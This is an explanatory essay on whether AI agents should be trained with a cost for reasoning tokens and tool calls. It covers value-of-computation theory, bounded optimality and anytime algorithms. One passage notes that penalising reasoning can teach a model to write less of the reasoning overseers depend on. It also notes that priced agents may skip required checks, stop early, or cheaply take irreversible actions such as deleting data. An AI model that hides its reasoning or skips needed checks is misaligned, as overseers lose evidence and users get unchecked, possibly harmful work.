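# Should AI agents be trained to price their own deliberation and tool use?

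## What it means for an agent to price its own computation

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a task over many steps. At each step it can reason further, look something up, run a test, ask a person or act, all of which take time and money. Developers can train the agent to economize by subtracting a penalty from its score for each step it uses. They can also train it without a penalty and limit its spending in other ways. The choice may affect how carefully the agent checks its work.

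Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to fix a bug in a billing program, and after a few minutes the agent has written a change of several lines that looks right. It can submit the change now, spend more reasoning on rereading the surrounding code, or run the project's tests, which take four minutes and may reveal a mistake. It can also ask the programmer whether customers on old contracts should get the new treatment, which takes the agent almost no effort but interrupts the programmer. The best choice depends on how likely the change is to be wrong, how likely each step is to reveal it, what the step costs, and what a wrong change would do to the customers. Theorists call this balance the value of computation, which is the expected improvement in the chosen action minus the cost of the computing. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tests a small version of this choice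 in an experiment. An agent has to read a data file in an unknown format, and it can either test its assumptions about the format or write the code at once and see whether it works.

### Agents, tokens and tool calls

In such an agent, a language model makes the choices. The model is a program that predicts text in tokens, short pieces of text that each correspond to a number. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, explains the process for Anthropic's coding agent. The model predicts one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the whole computation again for the next, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 passes through the model. The model also writes reasoning tokens, which are not part of the reply, as it works through the problem before and between its actions. For a language model, deliberation means writing these tokens. According to OpenAI's developer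 guide, a model may write anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, depending on the problem. OpenAI does not show them to developers who use its models through its programming interface, but it bills for them as output.

A tool call is model output in a fixed format that names a tool and what to do with it, such as a search engine and a query, or a command that runs the tests. Ordinary software around the model carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model continues. In an example from Anthropic's *Task budgets*, a user asks for a security audit of some code. The model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a first command, and the command returns 2,800 tokens. The model then writes 4,000 more, including a second command, which returns 1,200, and finishes with a 6,000-token report. The new material totals 19,000 tokens, but the software also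 resends the whole history as input with every request.

Agents cost more than their final answers would suggest. *Toward Efficient Agents* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cost of a plain language model as roughly the number of tokens times a price per token. For an agent, it adds terms for tools, memory and retries, and notes that the output of one step becomes an input cost of the next. As a result, one unhelpful tool call early on adds cost and delay to every remaining turn, as *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) points out.

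### How a reward becomes behaviour

The training signal often includes none of this cost. In reinforcement learning, the model makes complete attempts at a task, called rollouts. A program gives each rollout a score, called the reward, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights (its internal numbers) to make output like that of the high-scoring rollouts more likely.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe a case in detail. For each question their model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, produced 16 rollouts. A program checked whether the final answer was correct and in the required format. A method called GRPO then compared each rollout with the others for the same question, by computing an "advantage":

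advantage = (reward of this rollout − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes the tokens of a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The model had no examples of good reasoning to copy, yet its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its responses also grew steadily longer, with more checking and reflection. This suggests that at least some of the extra length was useful, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the finished DeepSeek-R1 still overthinks some easy questions.

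Suppose the coding agent makes four attempts at the billing bug, two right and two wrong, with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so both correct attempts get an advantage of +1, even if one made 2 tool calls and the other made 20. If each call instead subtracts 0.01 from the reward, and the wrong attempts made 5 calls each, the rewards become 0.98, 0.80, −0.05 and −0.05. The advantages of the correct attempts are then about 1.18 and 0.80, so training still reinforces both, but it reinforces the one with fewer calls more.

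The charge matters much more when all four attempts are right. Without a charge, the rewards would be equal and the agent would learn nothing from comparing them. Adding one makes the rewards differ only with the number of calls, and because the formula divides by the spread, the advantages are the same whether the charge is 0.01 or 0.0001. So on tasks the agent has already mastered, even a tiny charge can push it toward fewer calls as strongly as a larger one would, at least under this version of the method.

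A reward for final correctness alone doesn't penalise extra steps, so running another test raises the expected reward if it makes a right answer even slightly more likely. Ye and colleagues say that such a reward makes extra exploration rational, and *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of turns with tool calls grew by 65% over the course of such training. Developers limit the size of a rollout, but nothing in the reward favours stopping before the limit. Guo and colleagues allowed 32,768 tokens at first and 65,536 later, and both accuracy and response length jumped when they raised the limit. Training for tool use commonly limits the number of calls per rollout, as *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) notes.

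Outside training, someone pays for an agent's computation. According to Hallie, Anthropic charges the same rate for reasoning, tool calls and text. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* observes that programmers used to pay a flat fee or nothing for their tools, so a single task hardly had a price of its own, but with a coding agent it does. The programmer also waits for the result. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026) adds the fees of outside tools, the time of the people who supervise the agent, and the risk of damage to whatever the agent is working on. A reward for correctness alone gives all of these zero weight.

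### Price, prompt, budget and effort

Developers and users have at least four ways to make an agent use less computation. They are easy to confuse because each may look the same from the outside, as a shorter run.

A price in the training reward changes the model's weights. The developer subtracts an amount for each unit of computation or each tool call, or multiplies the reward by a factor below 1. Ding and colleagues multiply the reward for a correct answer by one such factor for each test of the file format and by another for each attempt at running code. If the factors are 0.9 and 0.8, two tests and one run leave 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.65, of the full reward. A wrong answer earns nothing, however few tests and runs the agent used. After training, the price no longer applies, but the agent keeps a disposition to stop sooner. It need not calculate anything or represent a price to do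 so. The person who later runs the agent has no direct way to see or cancel the price used in training.

A price in the prompt, by contrast, is information that a user can change from one task to the next. Ding and colleagues wrote the reward formula into the agent's instructions, along with the task's discount factors and a reminder that a smaller factor means a more expensive action. They gave these instructions to a model that had not been trained under the charge and to a copy that had, which separates the effect of training from that of the prompt. The average reward after the discount was 0.229 for the untrained model and 0.259 for the trained copy. A stated price helps only as far as the model can already use it. On a question-answering task, the untrained model sometimes mentioned the price in its reasoning and then decided on other grounds.

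A hard budget puts no price on individual steps; the agent can keep taking them without penalty until it reaches the limit, and then it must stop. OpenAI lets developers cap the total number of output tokens, but warns that the model may reach the cap while still reasoning, in which case the developer pays and gets no visible answer. Anthropic also offers a softer kind of budget, in which the software gives the model a running countdown of its remaining tokens so that it can pace itself and finish in good order. Anthropic says the model may overrun this budget if stopping midway would do more harm than finishing. The countdown is more like a price in the prompt than a cap in that it is a message to the model.

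An effort setting is a control, typically running from "low" to "max", that lets the user ask for more or less work. Anthropic's *Effort* describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget", and it affects reasoning, text and tool calls alike. The same guide warns that one of the company's cheaper models, Claude Haiku 5.5, is more likely at the low setting to skip a search, stop early or skip a check when its instructions are long. The level reaches the model as part of the request, and the model has learned in training how to behave at each level, as Hallie explains. Hallie does not say whether that training penalised token use, but a penalty can be used to teach a model such a setting. Ye and colleagues put a "low" or "high" tag in the prompt during training and penalised tool calls more heavily under "low", so that the user can later choose either behaviour from the same model.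 They also capped each run at 20 calls, so their system combines three of the four devices.

The difference matters when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose the billing agent submits its change without running the tests. If a low effort setting caused this, the user can raise the setting, as Hallie recommends for such mistakes. If a charge for computation during training caused it, there may be no setting to raise, and the user may not know that the charge existed.

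### The question

Should an agent learn the trade-off between thinking and acting from a charge during training, and how does such a charge affect its caution? Caution here means willingness to check whether a planned action or a finished result is right before acting on it. More caution is not always better. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) treats rerunning a test that has already passed, or adding checks that nobody requested, as a fault, and submitting without a required check as equally a fault. A good price would remove the needless reruns and keep the required checks. A developer who rejects a training charge can still limit computation with prompts, budgets and effort settings.

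The case for charging agents for computation begins with waste. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) found that fetching the same code again, repeating identical tests on unchanged code and rewriting near-identical scripts account for up to 22.75% of the cost of a task. The user also has to wait while the agent does this. An agent can always check its work once more. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) quotes a model that had passed every test and then set out to verify its work again to be "absolutely confident", though the prompt had pressed it for certainty. *Termination Lag* (2026) describes agents that keep working after they have a correct fix. Extra thoroughness can also add very little. In *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026), generating five candidate actions at every step and having a verifier score them raised the share of solved tasks from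 75.5% to 76.0%, at 2.32 times the cost. On this view, an agent that has never been charged for computation has had no reason to learn which steps are worth taking, and users can hardly work out the right budget for every task themselves.

One objection to training agents to price their computation is that they may check their work less, because every check adds to the price but helps only when something is wrong. In *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026), halving the target for tool costs lowered accuracy by 3.14 points, apparently because the agent did less cross-checking. Ye and colleagues trained a comparison model with a conventional efficiency reward, and it drifted toward making no tool calls at all. Agents already stop too soon in some cases, such as one in *SWE-Marathon* (2026) that had nearly used up its budget and submitted a compiler that passed 778 of 780 visible tests but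 scored zero. A separate worry is that penalizing reasoning tokens rewards a model for writing down less of its reasoning, and the written reasoning is much of the evidence a human overseer has. The price may also fail to reflect the harm an action can do. Liu and Li point out that deleting data takes very few tokens and can do irreversible harm. A per-token penalty would be small for the deletion and larger if the agent first checked whether a backup existed.

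## How the value of a computation is defined and estimated

Decision theorists measure what a computation is worth by adapting the value of information, a theory the decision analyst Ronald Howard published in 1966. The value of learning a fact is the expected reward of choosing after learning it minus the expected reward of choosing now. According to Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012) in *Selecting Computations*, Matheson applied this idea to computation in 1968, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using it to control the search of a chess program. Good later named the resulting standard "type II" rationality, which Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, quote as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs". Type I rationality is the ordinary kind, which leaves those costs out.

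Howard's measure can be applied to thought if the result of thinking is treated as information the agent doesn't yet have. Running the tests on its billing fix tells the coding agent something new about the program, while rereading code already in front of it adds no new facts. A perfect reasoner would have drawn the conclusion from that code at once, but a limited reasoner can't predict what it will conclude, any more than it can predict a test result. Hay and colleagues therefore treat a computation as a random variable whose value the agent learns by carrying it out. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, likewise use one model for deliberating and for gathering information. The same calculation can therefore be used for a page of reasoning and a tool call, although they take different amounts of time and money.

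In the late 1980s several researchers built programs on this basis. Horvitz (1990), in *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, computed an "expected value of computation" for urgent medical decisions, where the patient may get worse while the program refines its probabilities. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated deliberation itself as a sequence of decisions and used the theory to control search in the board game Othello. Most later authors start from their 1991 definition of the value of a computation.

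### The formula

Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, give Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of computation, or VOC, in words. In symbols it comes to

VOC(c, b) = E[U(B) − K] − U(b)

Here c is the computation the agent is considering, and b is the agent's current beliefs, including how likely it thinks each outcome is. U(b) is the expected reward of the action that looks best given b. B is what the agent will believe when it stops, having done c and then continued as well as possible, and K is the total cost of c and everything that follows it. The agent knows neither B nor K in advance, so E averages over their possible values, weighted by probability. The agent should do the computation with the highest VOC, or stop and act if none is above zero.

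If c is going to be the last computation, the formula becomes simpler:

VOC₁(c, b) = E[U(b′)] − U(b) − cost(c)

where b′ is the agent's belief after seeing the result of c. The gain, E[U(b′)] − U(b), can't be negative. An agent could always do the computation, ignore the result and take the action it would have taken anyway, which earns U(b) on average. An agent that is free to switch can only do better. It follows that a computation brings a gain only if some possible result would make the agent switch. Liu (1999), in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a chapter of Russell and Wefald's book, accordingly lists two kinds of computation to avoid: those that can make no difference, and those whose cost in time outweighs the gain.

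Suppose the coding agent can choose between a new patch, A, which is worth 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't, and a crude workaround, B, which is certain to be worth 0.5. If A has a 0.6 probability of working, the agent should choose it without further thought, for an expected value of 0.6. If the agent can first find out whether A works, it will choose A when it does and B when it doesn't, for an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The gain is 0.2, so if finding out has a cost of 0.05, the VOC is 0.15. If B were worth 0 instead, the agent could do no better than A whatever it found, so the gain would be zero and the VOC −0.05, even though the agent is just as unsure about A.

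Most checks are less reliable than this. Suppose a test gives the right verdict on A 80% of the time, whether or not A works. A bad result lowers the chance that A works to about 0.27, so the agent switches to B. Using the test raises the expected reward by 0.10, to 0.70. If the test is right only 60% of the time, a bad result lowers the chance that A works to 0.5, which makes A as good as B. The agent then has no reason to switch, so the test has no value even though it gives some information about A.

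All of these figures depend on the agent's own beliefs, so an overconfident agent can apply the formula correctly and still check too little. If the agent puts the chance of A working at 0.95 when the true chance is 0.6, it will calculate that a perfect check gains only 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025. At a cost of 0.05, it will skip a check that was worth 0.15 net.

### Why judging one step at a time fails

VOC₁ is much easier to compute than the full VOC because it requires no plan for later computations. Theorists call an agent that relies on it myopic. Suppose that option A is certain to be worth 0.5, and that option B is worth 1 if two independent facts both hold and nothing otherwise. Each fact has probability 0.5, so B's expected value is 0.25 and the agent prefers A. If the agent checks one fact and it holds, B's expected value rises to 0.5, which only equals A's. If the fact fails, B is worth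 nothing. Neither result makes B better than A, so the gain from one check is zero. If each check reduces the agent's reward by 0.03, VOC₁ is −0.03, and a myopic agent takes A without checking.

A better plan is to check the first fact and go on to the second only if the first holds. Both facts hold with probability 0.25, and the agent then takes B and earns 1 instead of 0.5, so the average gain is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Each check costs 0.03, and the agent needs the second only half the time, so the expected cost is 0.03 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.045. The true VOC of the first check is the plan's expected net gain, 0.125 − 0.045 = 0.08.

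Much of a coding agent's work is useful only because it makes later steps possible. Installing the packages that a test suite needs doesn't show whether a patch is right, so an agent that valued each tool call by its immediate effect on the decision would never install them and could never run the tests.

The same thing happens when evidence builds up gradually. Callaway and colleagues describe an emergency manager who has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20, and the initial chance of a bad hit is 0.1. Not evacuating therefore has an expected cost of 2, so the manager should evacuate. In their model, one weather simulation that shows no serious damage lowers the chance to 0.05 and the expected cost of not evacuating to 1, the same as evacuating. A second such simulation lowers that expected cost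 to about 0.67. The first simulation is therefore worth nothing by itself, but running two saves 0.285 on average, before subtracting the cost of running them.

Hay and colleagues proved that whenever the myopic agent computes, the optimal agent would compute too, but the myopic agent may stop where the optimal one would continue. They also proved that stopping is optimal if the myopic agent would stop now and at every point it could reach by computing further. Callaway and colleagues note that the myopic policy is also optimal when each further computation brings less benefit than the one before. An agent trained with a price on computation may therefore check too little, even when the price is correct, if it learns to judge each step by its immediate return.

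The value of a check also depends on the agent's alternatives, so a developer can't write it down once as a fixed number. Hay and colleagues give an example with three actions. The first yields −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, the second yields 0.25 or 1.75 with equal probability, and the third yields a known amount. Finding out what either uncertain action yields subtracts 0.2 from the agent's total. If the known amount is 0, the agent should check the first action. If only the known amount changes, from 0 to 1, the agent should check the second action instead.

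### Deliberation as a decision process

The phrase "carried on as well as it possibly could" in the definition of VOC conceals a good deal of work, since the agent has to know the best continuation after every possible result. Hay and colleagues set this out as a metalevel decision process. It is a Markov decision process, the standard model of step-by-step choice, except that the steps are thoughts. The state is the list of results obtained so far. The available actions are the computations the agent could do next, plus the option to stop. Each computation adds its result to the list and costs c. When the agent stops, it receives the expected reward of the action that then looks best. The value of a policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every state, is

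V = E[max μᵢ − cN]

where μᵢ is the expected reward of action i at the moment of stopping, max picks the best of these, and N is the number of computations the agent has done.

*Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) gives a more general version, in which the state is the whole transcript of computations and results, and no shorter summary of the agent's beliefs is required. This fits a language-model agent fairly well, because its input is a growing record of its reasoning and tool results. To model a budget, one includes the remaining amount in the state and rules out any computation that would exceed it.

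On average, the optimal policy does no more computations than the value of perfect information divided by c, which in the first example above is 0.2 ÷ 0.05 = 4. A single run can go on much longer. Suppose one option succeeds half the time, and another succeeds either one third or two thirds of the time, but the agent doesn't know which. It can simulate the second option, and only the difference between the number of successes and failures matters. If the cost of each simulation is low enough, the agent should continue whenever the two counts are nearly equal, and they may stay that way for any length of time. The total cost of the simulations can then exceed what the decision was worth, even though the agent was right to continue at each point, because past costs can't be recovered and the cost of the next simulation is still low. In other cases, the number of simulations has a firm limit.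 When the agent compares a known option with one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, it should never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, or 22 at a cost of 0.01 each.

Hay and colleagues also tested the approach in Go, on a small 9-by-9 board. They took a strong program that chose its moves by simulating thousands of games, and made it use an estimate of the value of information to pick simulations at the first step. The modified program also stopped simulating when the estimated value of another simulation fell below a threshold, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. With 10,000 simulations per move, it won 64% of its games against the original. The threshold acted as the price of a simulation, representing what that simulation would be worth on a later move, and they found a good one by trying several and counting wins. A developer who charges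 an agent for tokens also has to set a price, but it may have to reflect money or a user's time, which the developer can't learn from the training task.

### How hard the exact answer is

Solving such a process exactly is often infeasible. Conitzer and Sandholm studied three problems that most systems for controlling deliberation have to solve in some form. The simplest is dividing a fixed amount of time among several tasks when the agent knows precisely how much each extra minute would improve each one. They proved that even this problem is NP-complete, which places it in a large family of problems that no known method solves quickly in every large case. Deciding which of several actions to evaluate next is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem in that family, even if a single step reveals an action's value and the only possible values are −1, 0 and 1. Choosing a series of tests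 to identify the agent's situation is PSPACE-hard, which theorists believe is harder still.

One of their examples suggests why this is difficult. A robot reaches a gap in the floor that is equally likely to be a staircase, a hole or a canyon. It gains 2 by going down a staircase and 1 by jumping over a hole. The wrong move destroys it, so it should walk away unless it is certain what the gap is. It can test whether it is indoors, whether a dropped object hits the ground, and whether it can walk around the gap. If it has time for one test, it should find out whether it is indoors, because no other test can make it certain by itself. If it has time for two, it should drop the object first and use the result to choose the second test. This plan has an expected gain of 5/12, compared with 1/3 for any plan that starts with a different test. The best first test therefore depends on how many tests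 will follow, and the number of possible plans grows very quickly as tests are added.

These proofs cover deliberation under a limit. Conitzer and Sandholm left for later work the case where deliberation reduces the agent's payoff, and they don't present their results as an argument against controlling deliberation. The hardness results also concern the worst cases, and an approximation may do well on the cases an agent meets. Hay and colleagues offer one called the blinkered policy, which considers any number of computations but only about one action at a time. It would solve the example with two facts, since both facts concern B. But it requires each computation to bear on a single action, which rules out most planning.

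### Learning to estimate it

Callaway and colleagues proposed to learn the estimate instead. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, relies on the fact that the gain from a computation, if the agent continues well, normally lies between two quantities that are easier to calculate. At the lower end is the gain from doing this one computation and stopping. At the upper end is the gain from learning everything. The method estimates VOC as a weighted mixture:

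estimated VOC = w₁ × (gain from one step) + w₂ × (gain from knowing everything) + w₃ × (gain from knowing everything relevant to c) − w₄ × cost(c)

The first three weights add to 1. The fourth is at least 1, because one computation may commit the agent to running others, which add their own costs. The method tries different weights on many practice problems and keeps those with which the agent earns the most after costs.

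The example with two facts shows why this helps. Before any check, the gain from one step is 0 and the gain from knowing everything is 0.125. If we leave out the third term, give the first two equal weight and set w₄ to 1.5, the estimate is 0.0625 − 0.045 = 0.0175, so the agent makes the first check. If the fact holds, both gains rise to 0.25 and the agent makes the second check. If it fails, both gains are zero and the agent stops. With these weights the crude estimate reproduces the best plan, though other weights would not.

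Callaway and colleagues tested the method on small artificial problems, including some for which they could compute the optimal policy. In one, the agent predicted which of two outcomes would occur and could first gather up to 29 pieces of evidence, with a penalty for each. The learned policy came within 5.19% of the optimum at every penalty they tried. Where the optimal policy gathered more than one piece, it beat the myopic policy by 20.3% on average. In a separate analysis, the one-step estimate improved as the penalty per computation rose. At a penalty of 0.001, the gain from knowing everything received most of the weight in predicting the true VOC. At 0.1, the one-step gain predicted it perfectly, presumably because a second step was seldom worth the penalty.

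In another problem the agent chose among two to five options after simulating them. The scores below are average rewards after costs.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.660 |
| Blinkered | 0.656 |
| Learned estimate | 0.654 |
| Myopic | 0.60 |
| Deep Q-network | 0.58 |
| Always think as long as possible | 0.20 |

The deep Q-network, a general-purpose reinforcement learning method, had to learn a policy from rewards alone, with no hints about the value of information. After more than 200,000 training episodes, it did slightly worse than the myopic rule, while the learned estimate needed fewer than a fifth as many episodes. The network and the problem were both small by today's standards, so the result is weak evidence about how well a large language model would learn the same thing. Still, it shows that a reward that correctly penalizes computation doesn't guarantee that training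 will find a good policy for when to compute.

When the agent had to plan a path through a branching tree, the learned estimate scored 0.392 per step, compared with 0.307 for the myopic policy and −1.740 for unlimited thinking. Its advantage over the myopic policy grew with the size of the tree. The method has limits that would matter for a real agent. It assumes an exact model of what each computation might reveal, and calculating the gain from knowing everything takes exponentially more computation as the number of unknowns grows.

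### Who pays for deciding whether to think?

Estimating the VOC is itself a computation that takes time. If an agent should think only when thinking is worth the time, it should also estimate the VOC only when the estimate is worth the time. Deciding that requires another estimate, and so on without end. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) shows that this problem arises in practice. For a standard class of planning problems, the time needed to decide optimally how long to plan grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but the decision is still appreciably more work than the planning, so the agent would have to ration that work too. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) treats the regress as a reason to look for a different theory of limited rationality.

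The economist Barton Lipman analysed the regress in 1991 and gave conditions under which it has a fixed point, a way of deciding that remains the best choice however many further levels the agent considers. His result shows that the idea of optimally deciding how to decide is coherent under those conditions, but it doesn't provide a way to do so with little computation.

Horvitz argued that the regress is a problem only if each level is as difficult as the one below it, and it need not be. A crude rule that takes a millisecond can govern a calculation that takes an hour. He treated the time spent choosing a strategy as a fixed deduction. If the agent has r seconds and choosing takes m of them, the value of the strategy is what it can achieve in r − m seconds. Callaway and colleagues did the same in the tornado case. The manager had 24 hours, and each simulation took between 15 minutes and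 16 hours. Choosing the next simulation took one to three milliseconds, and even when they allowed 3.6 seconds for it, the manager lost at most one simulation. The learned policy led to better evacuation decisions than spreading the simulations evenly. They didn't count the time spent training the policy, since that happened beforehand.

A rule that takes little computation may not always be enough. In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) asked how to divide time between planning a computation and carrying it out. Their total also includes a small constant for working out the division. If the aim is to reach a given result as soon as possible, the agent should plan until one more second of planning saves just one second of execution. Suppose a search would take 100 seconds unplanned, and m seconds of planning reduce it to 100 ÷ (1 + m). The agent should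 then plan for 9 seconds and search for 10, for a total of 19. If working out this division takes half a second, the total is 19.5. This step takes constant time, which avoids an endless regress of planning how to plan, but only because someone has already established how planning affects execution and solved the equation, leaving the agent to fill in the numbers.

### Bounded optimality and the role of training

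Russell and Subramanian made that prior work the centre of their theory. They objected that type II rationality, read literally, demands the best possible course of thought for each single decision, and that finding it may cost more than the decision itself. No real program can meet the demand. They proposed to judge programs instead. A program is bounded-optimal if it does as well as any program that the same machine could run:

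l* = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest V(l, M, E)

V is the average utility that program l achieves on machine M over E, the set of situations it may face, weighted by how likely each one is. V already reflects the time and resources the program uses for its own thinking, because they affect what happens, so no further level of thinking has to be accounted for separately. A machine with finite memory can run only a finite number of programs, so at least one of them must have the highest V, whether or not anyone can find it.

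Such a program may not itself weigh quality against time. Russell and Subramanian prove that, for a simple kind of machine that runs fixed procedures under a constant penalty per unit of time, the best program is the single procedure with the highest average quality minus time penalty. Suppose a coding agent has two procedures. Submitting at once takes a minute and is right 70% of the time. Running the tests first takes five minutes and is right 90% of the time. With a penalty of 0.02 per minute, they score 0.68 and 0.80, so the agent should always run the tests. With a penalty of 0.06, they score 0.64 and 0.60, so it should always submit at once. A more flexible program could test only the patches that look doubtful, and would probably beat both. In each case, the developer does the calculation once and the agent follows the resulting procedure without repeating it.

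Training is a natural place to settle which computations are worth doing because it searches over programs, and each setting of the model's weights is in effect a different program for the same machine. If the reward for a rollout is 1 for a correct answer minus 0.01 per tool call, the average reward is the probability of success minus 0.01 times the expected number of calls. This has the same form as V in the metalevel decision process. A model that maximised it perfectly would make a call exactly when the VOC was positive, without estimating the VOC. Developers have since tried [rewards built on VOC itself] for language models.

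The match holds for the average reward, but GRPO can distort it by dividing by the spread of rewards, as with the tiny penalty on tasks the agent had already mastered.

A developer also has to run the search only once, during training, and every later task benefits, while an agent that worked out its own policy would have to repeat that work for each task. Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman's *Reflection and action under scarce resources* (1989) made a similar point, proposing that past problem-solving be analysed offline so that a program could decide quickly under pressure. Russell and Subramanian give a guarantee for their simple machines. If each learned procedure falls short of the best one with the same running time by at most 0.02, and each estimate of quality is off by at most 0.01, then the assembled program is, with high probability, within 0.02 + 2 × 0.01 = 0.04 of the best possible.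 Nobody has a comparable guarantee for training a large language model, where the search may stall far from the best program.

Training the agent to make this decision also ties the decision to the situations, measure of utility and price used in training. If a wrong patch only loses the agent a point in training, the agent may learn to skip tests that a billing system needs. Russell and Subramanian point out that even a program built to handle many kinds of time pressure can't, in general, stop at the right moment without some information about the cost of delay. In the example with two procedures, the right habit changes when the price rises from 0.02 to 0.06 per minute. An agent that serves users with different costs therefore has to learn a policy that takes the price as an input, and someone has to supply that price.

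## Algorithms that can be stopped at any time, and when to stop them

An agent often cannot know how long it will have to think, because a user may interrupt it or a deadline may move. It can still act sensibly if it always has a usable answer ready. Dean and Boddy (1988), in *An Analysis of Time-Dependent Planning*, called methods that work this way "anytime algorithms". In their example, objects arrive on a conveyor belt at irregular intervals, and a robot has to classify each one before it reaches the end. The longer the robot studies an image, the more likely it is to be right, but it has less time for each object when they arrive close together.

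An anytime algorithm returns an answer whenever it is stopped, and its answers improve predictably with time. It can also pause and resume with almost no overhead. One example is a program that plans delivery routes, like the one used by the robot courier in *The control of reasoning in resource-bounded agents* (Schut and Wooldridge, 2001). The program starts with any route that visits every address and keeps looking for changes that shorten it, so the courier can set off at any moment with the best route found so far. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) notes that such methods suit problems where computing the best answer is infeasible or uneconomic.

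A performance profile describes how the expected quality of an algorithm's answer depends on running time. Researchers usually estimate it by running the algorithm on many problems and recording the results. Some algorithms have a one-shot profile, producing nothing of value until they finish. Others have diminishing returns, so each further second adds no more than the one before. The shape matters when an agent must divide its time among several tasks. This is hard in general, but Dean and Boddy found a fast method for profiles with diminishing returns. The method works back from the last deadline and gives each slice of time to whichever pending task would gain the most from it.

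### Interruptible and contract algorithms

Dean and Boddy's definition describes an interruptible algorithm. A contract algorithm must be given its running time at the start, because it uses that time to set parameters such as search depth. If stopped early, it may have nothing to return. Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues (2002), in *Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors*, point out that contract algorithms are often easier to design, and there is a general way to make one interruptible. The agent runs it for 1 second, then restarts it with 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on. When interrupted, the agent returns the result of the longest finished run.

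The worst moment for an interruption is just before a run ends. Just before 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds, the 8-second run hasn't finished, so the best available answer comes from the 4-second run. The agent has spent 3.75 times as long as it would have needed for that answer if it had known the deadline. This ratio approaches 4 as the runs get longer but never exceeds it. *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* (Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing, 1999) proved that no other sequence of runs on a single processor guarantees a smaller ratio. With m processors, Bernstein and colleagues showed that the best possible ratio is (m + 1)^((m + 1)/m) ÷ m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten.

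### When to stop

An interruptible algorithm always has an answer, but if nobody interrupts it, the agent has to choose when to stop. Let q(t) be the quality of the answer after t seconds, and let c be the value lost with each second, in the same units as quality. The net value is then q(t) − ct. At time t, running longer adds quality at the rate q′(t) and loses value at the rate c. With diminishing returns, the agent should therefore continue while q′(t) is greater than c and stop when the two are equal.

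Suppose q(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10) and each second of deliberation subtracts 0.02 from the answer's value. Quality improves at a rate of 0.1e^(−t/10), so the best time to stop is when this rate falls to 0.02, at about 16 seconds. The answer then has a quality of 0.8 and a net value of 0.8 − 0.32 = 0.48. Stopping after 5 seconds would have given a net value of 0.29, and stopping after 30 would have given 0.35. If the deduction per second doubles to 0.04, the best stopping time falls to about 9 seconds and the quality to 0.6. If the deduction is 0.1 or more per second, the agent shouldn't start.

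This rule is myopic, so it can stop too soon. If an algorithm produces nothing for 10 seconds and then an answer of quality 1, the agent stops at once, because computing for another moment adds a time penalty and no improvement. Waiting the full 10 seconds would have given a net value of 0.8, which is the quality of 1 minus a time penalty of 0.2.

### Monitoring progress

A profile gives an average, and a particular run may go much better or worse. Suppose half of an agent's tasks follow the profile above, and on the other half it makes no progress however long it works. If the agent has to fix its running time in advance, it does best with about 9 seconds, which gives an average net value of 0.12. If it can see its progress, it can abandon a hopeless task after one second and run the others for 16 seconds, which raises the average to 0.23.

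Hansen and Zilberstein (2001), in *Monitoring and control of anytime algorithms*, worked out how to make such decisions. They replaced the ordinary profile with one that gives the probability of reaching each quality level after a further interval, given the quality so far. The best policy then follows from

V(q, t) = max{ U(q, t), E[V(q′, t + Δt)] }

where U(q, t) is the value of stopping at time t with an answer of quality q, and q′ is the uncertain quality one interval later. A program can solve this by working backwards from the last possible moment. It does so before the agent starts, so during a run the agent only has to look up whether to continue. With diminishing returns, Hansen and Zilberstein add, the myopic rule is enough if it takes negligible time to apply and the cost of another second never falls.

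The agent also needs a measure of how good its answer is, which can be hard to get. A delivery program can calculate the length of its current route, but it doesn't have the length of the best one. A 260-mile route is nearly perfect if the best route is 250 miles, but poor if the best is 100. The monitor has to estimate how good the route is, and a bad estimate can make it stop at the wrong time.

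### Is a language model an anytime algorithm?

Software can stop a language model's reasoning at any token, but the model may not have an answer at that point. *Budget Internalization* (Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, on AIME problems. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the model never finished. With 64,000, it still failed to finish about 7% of the time. Left to itself, such a model behaves more like an algorithm with a one-shot profile, which gives no answer until it finishes.

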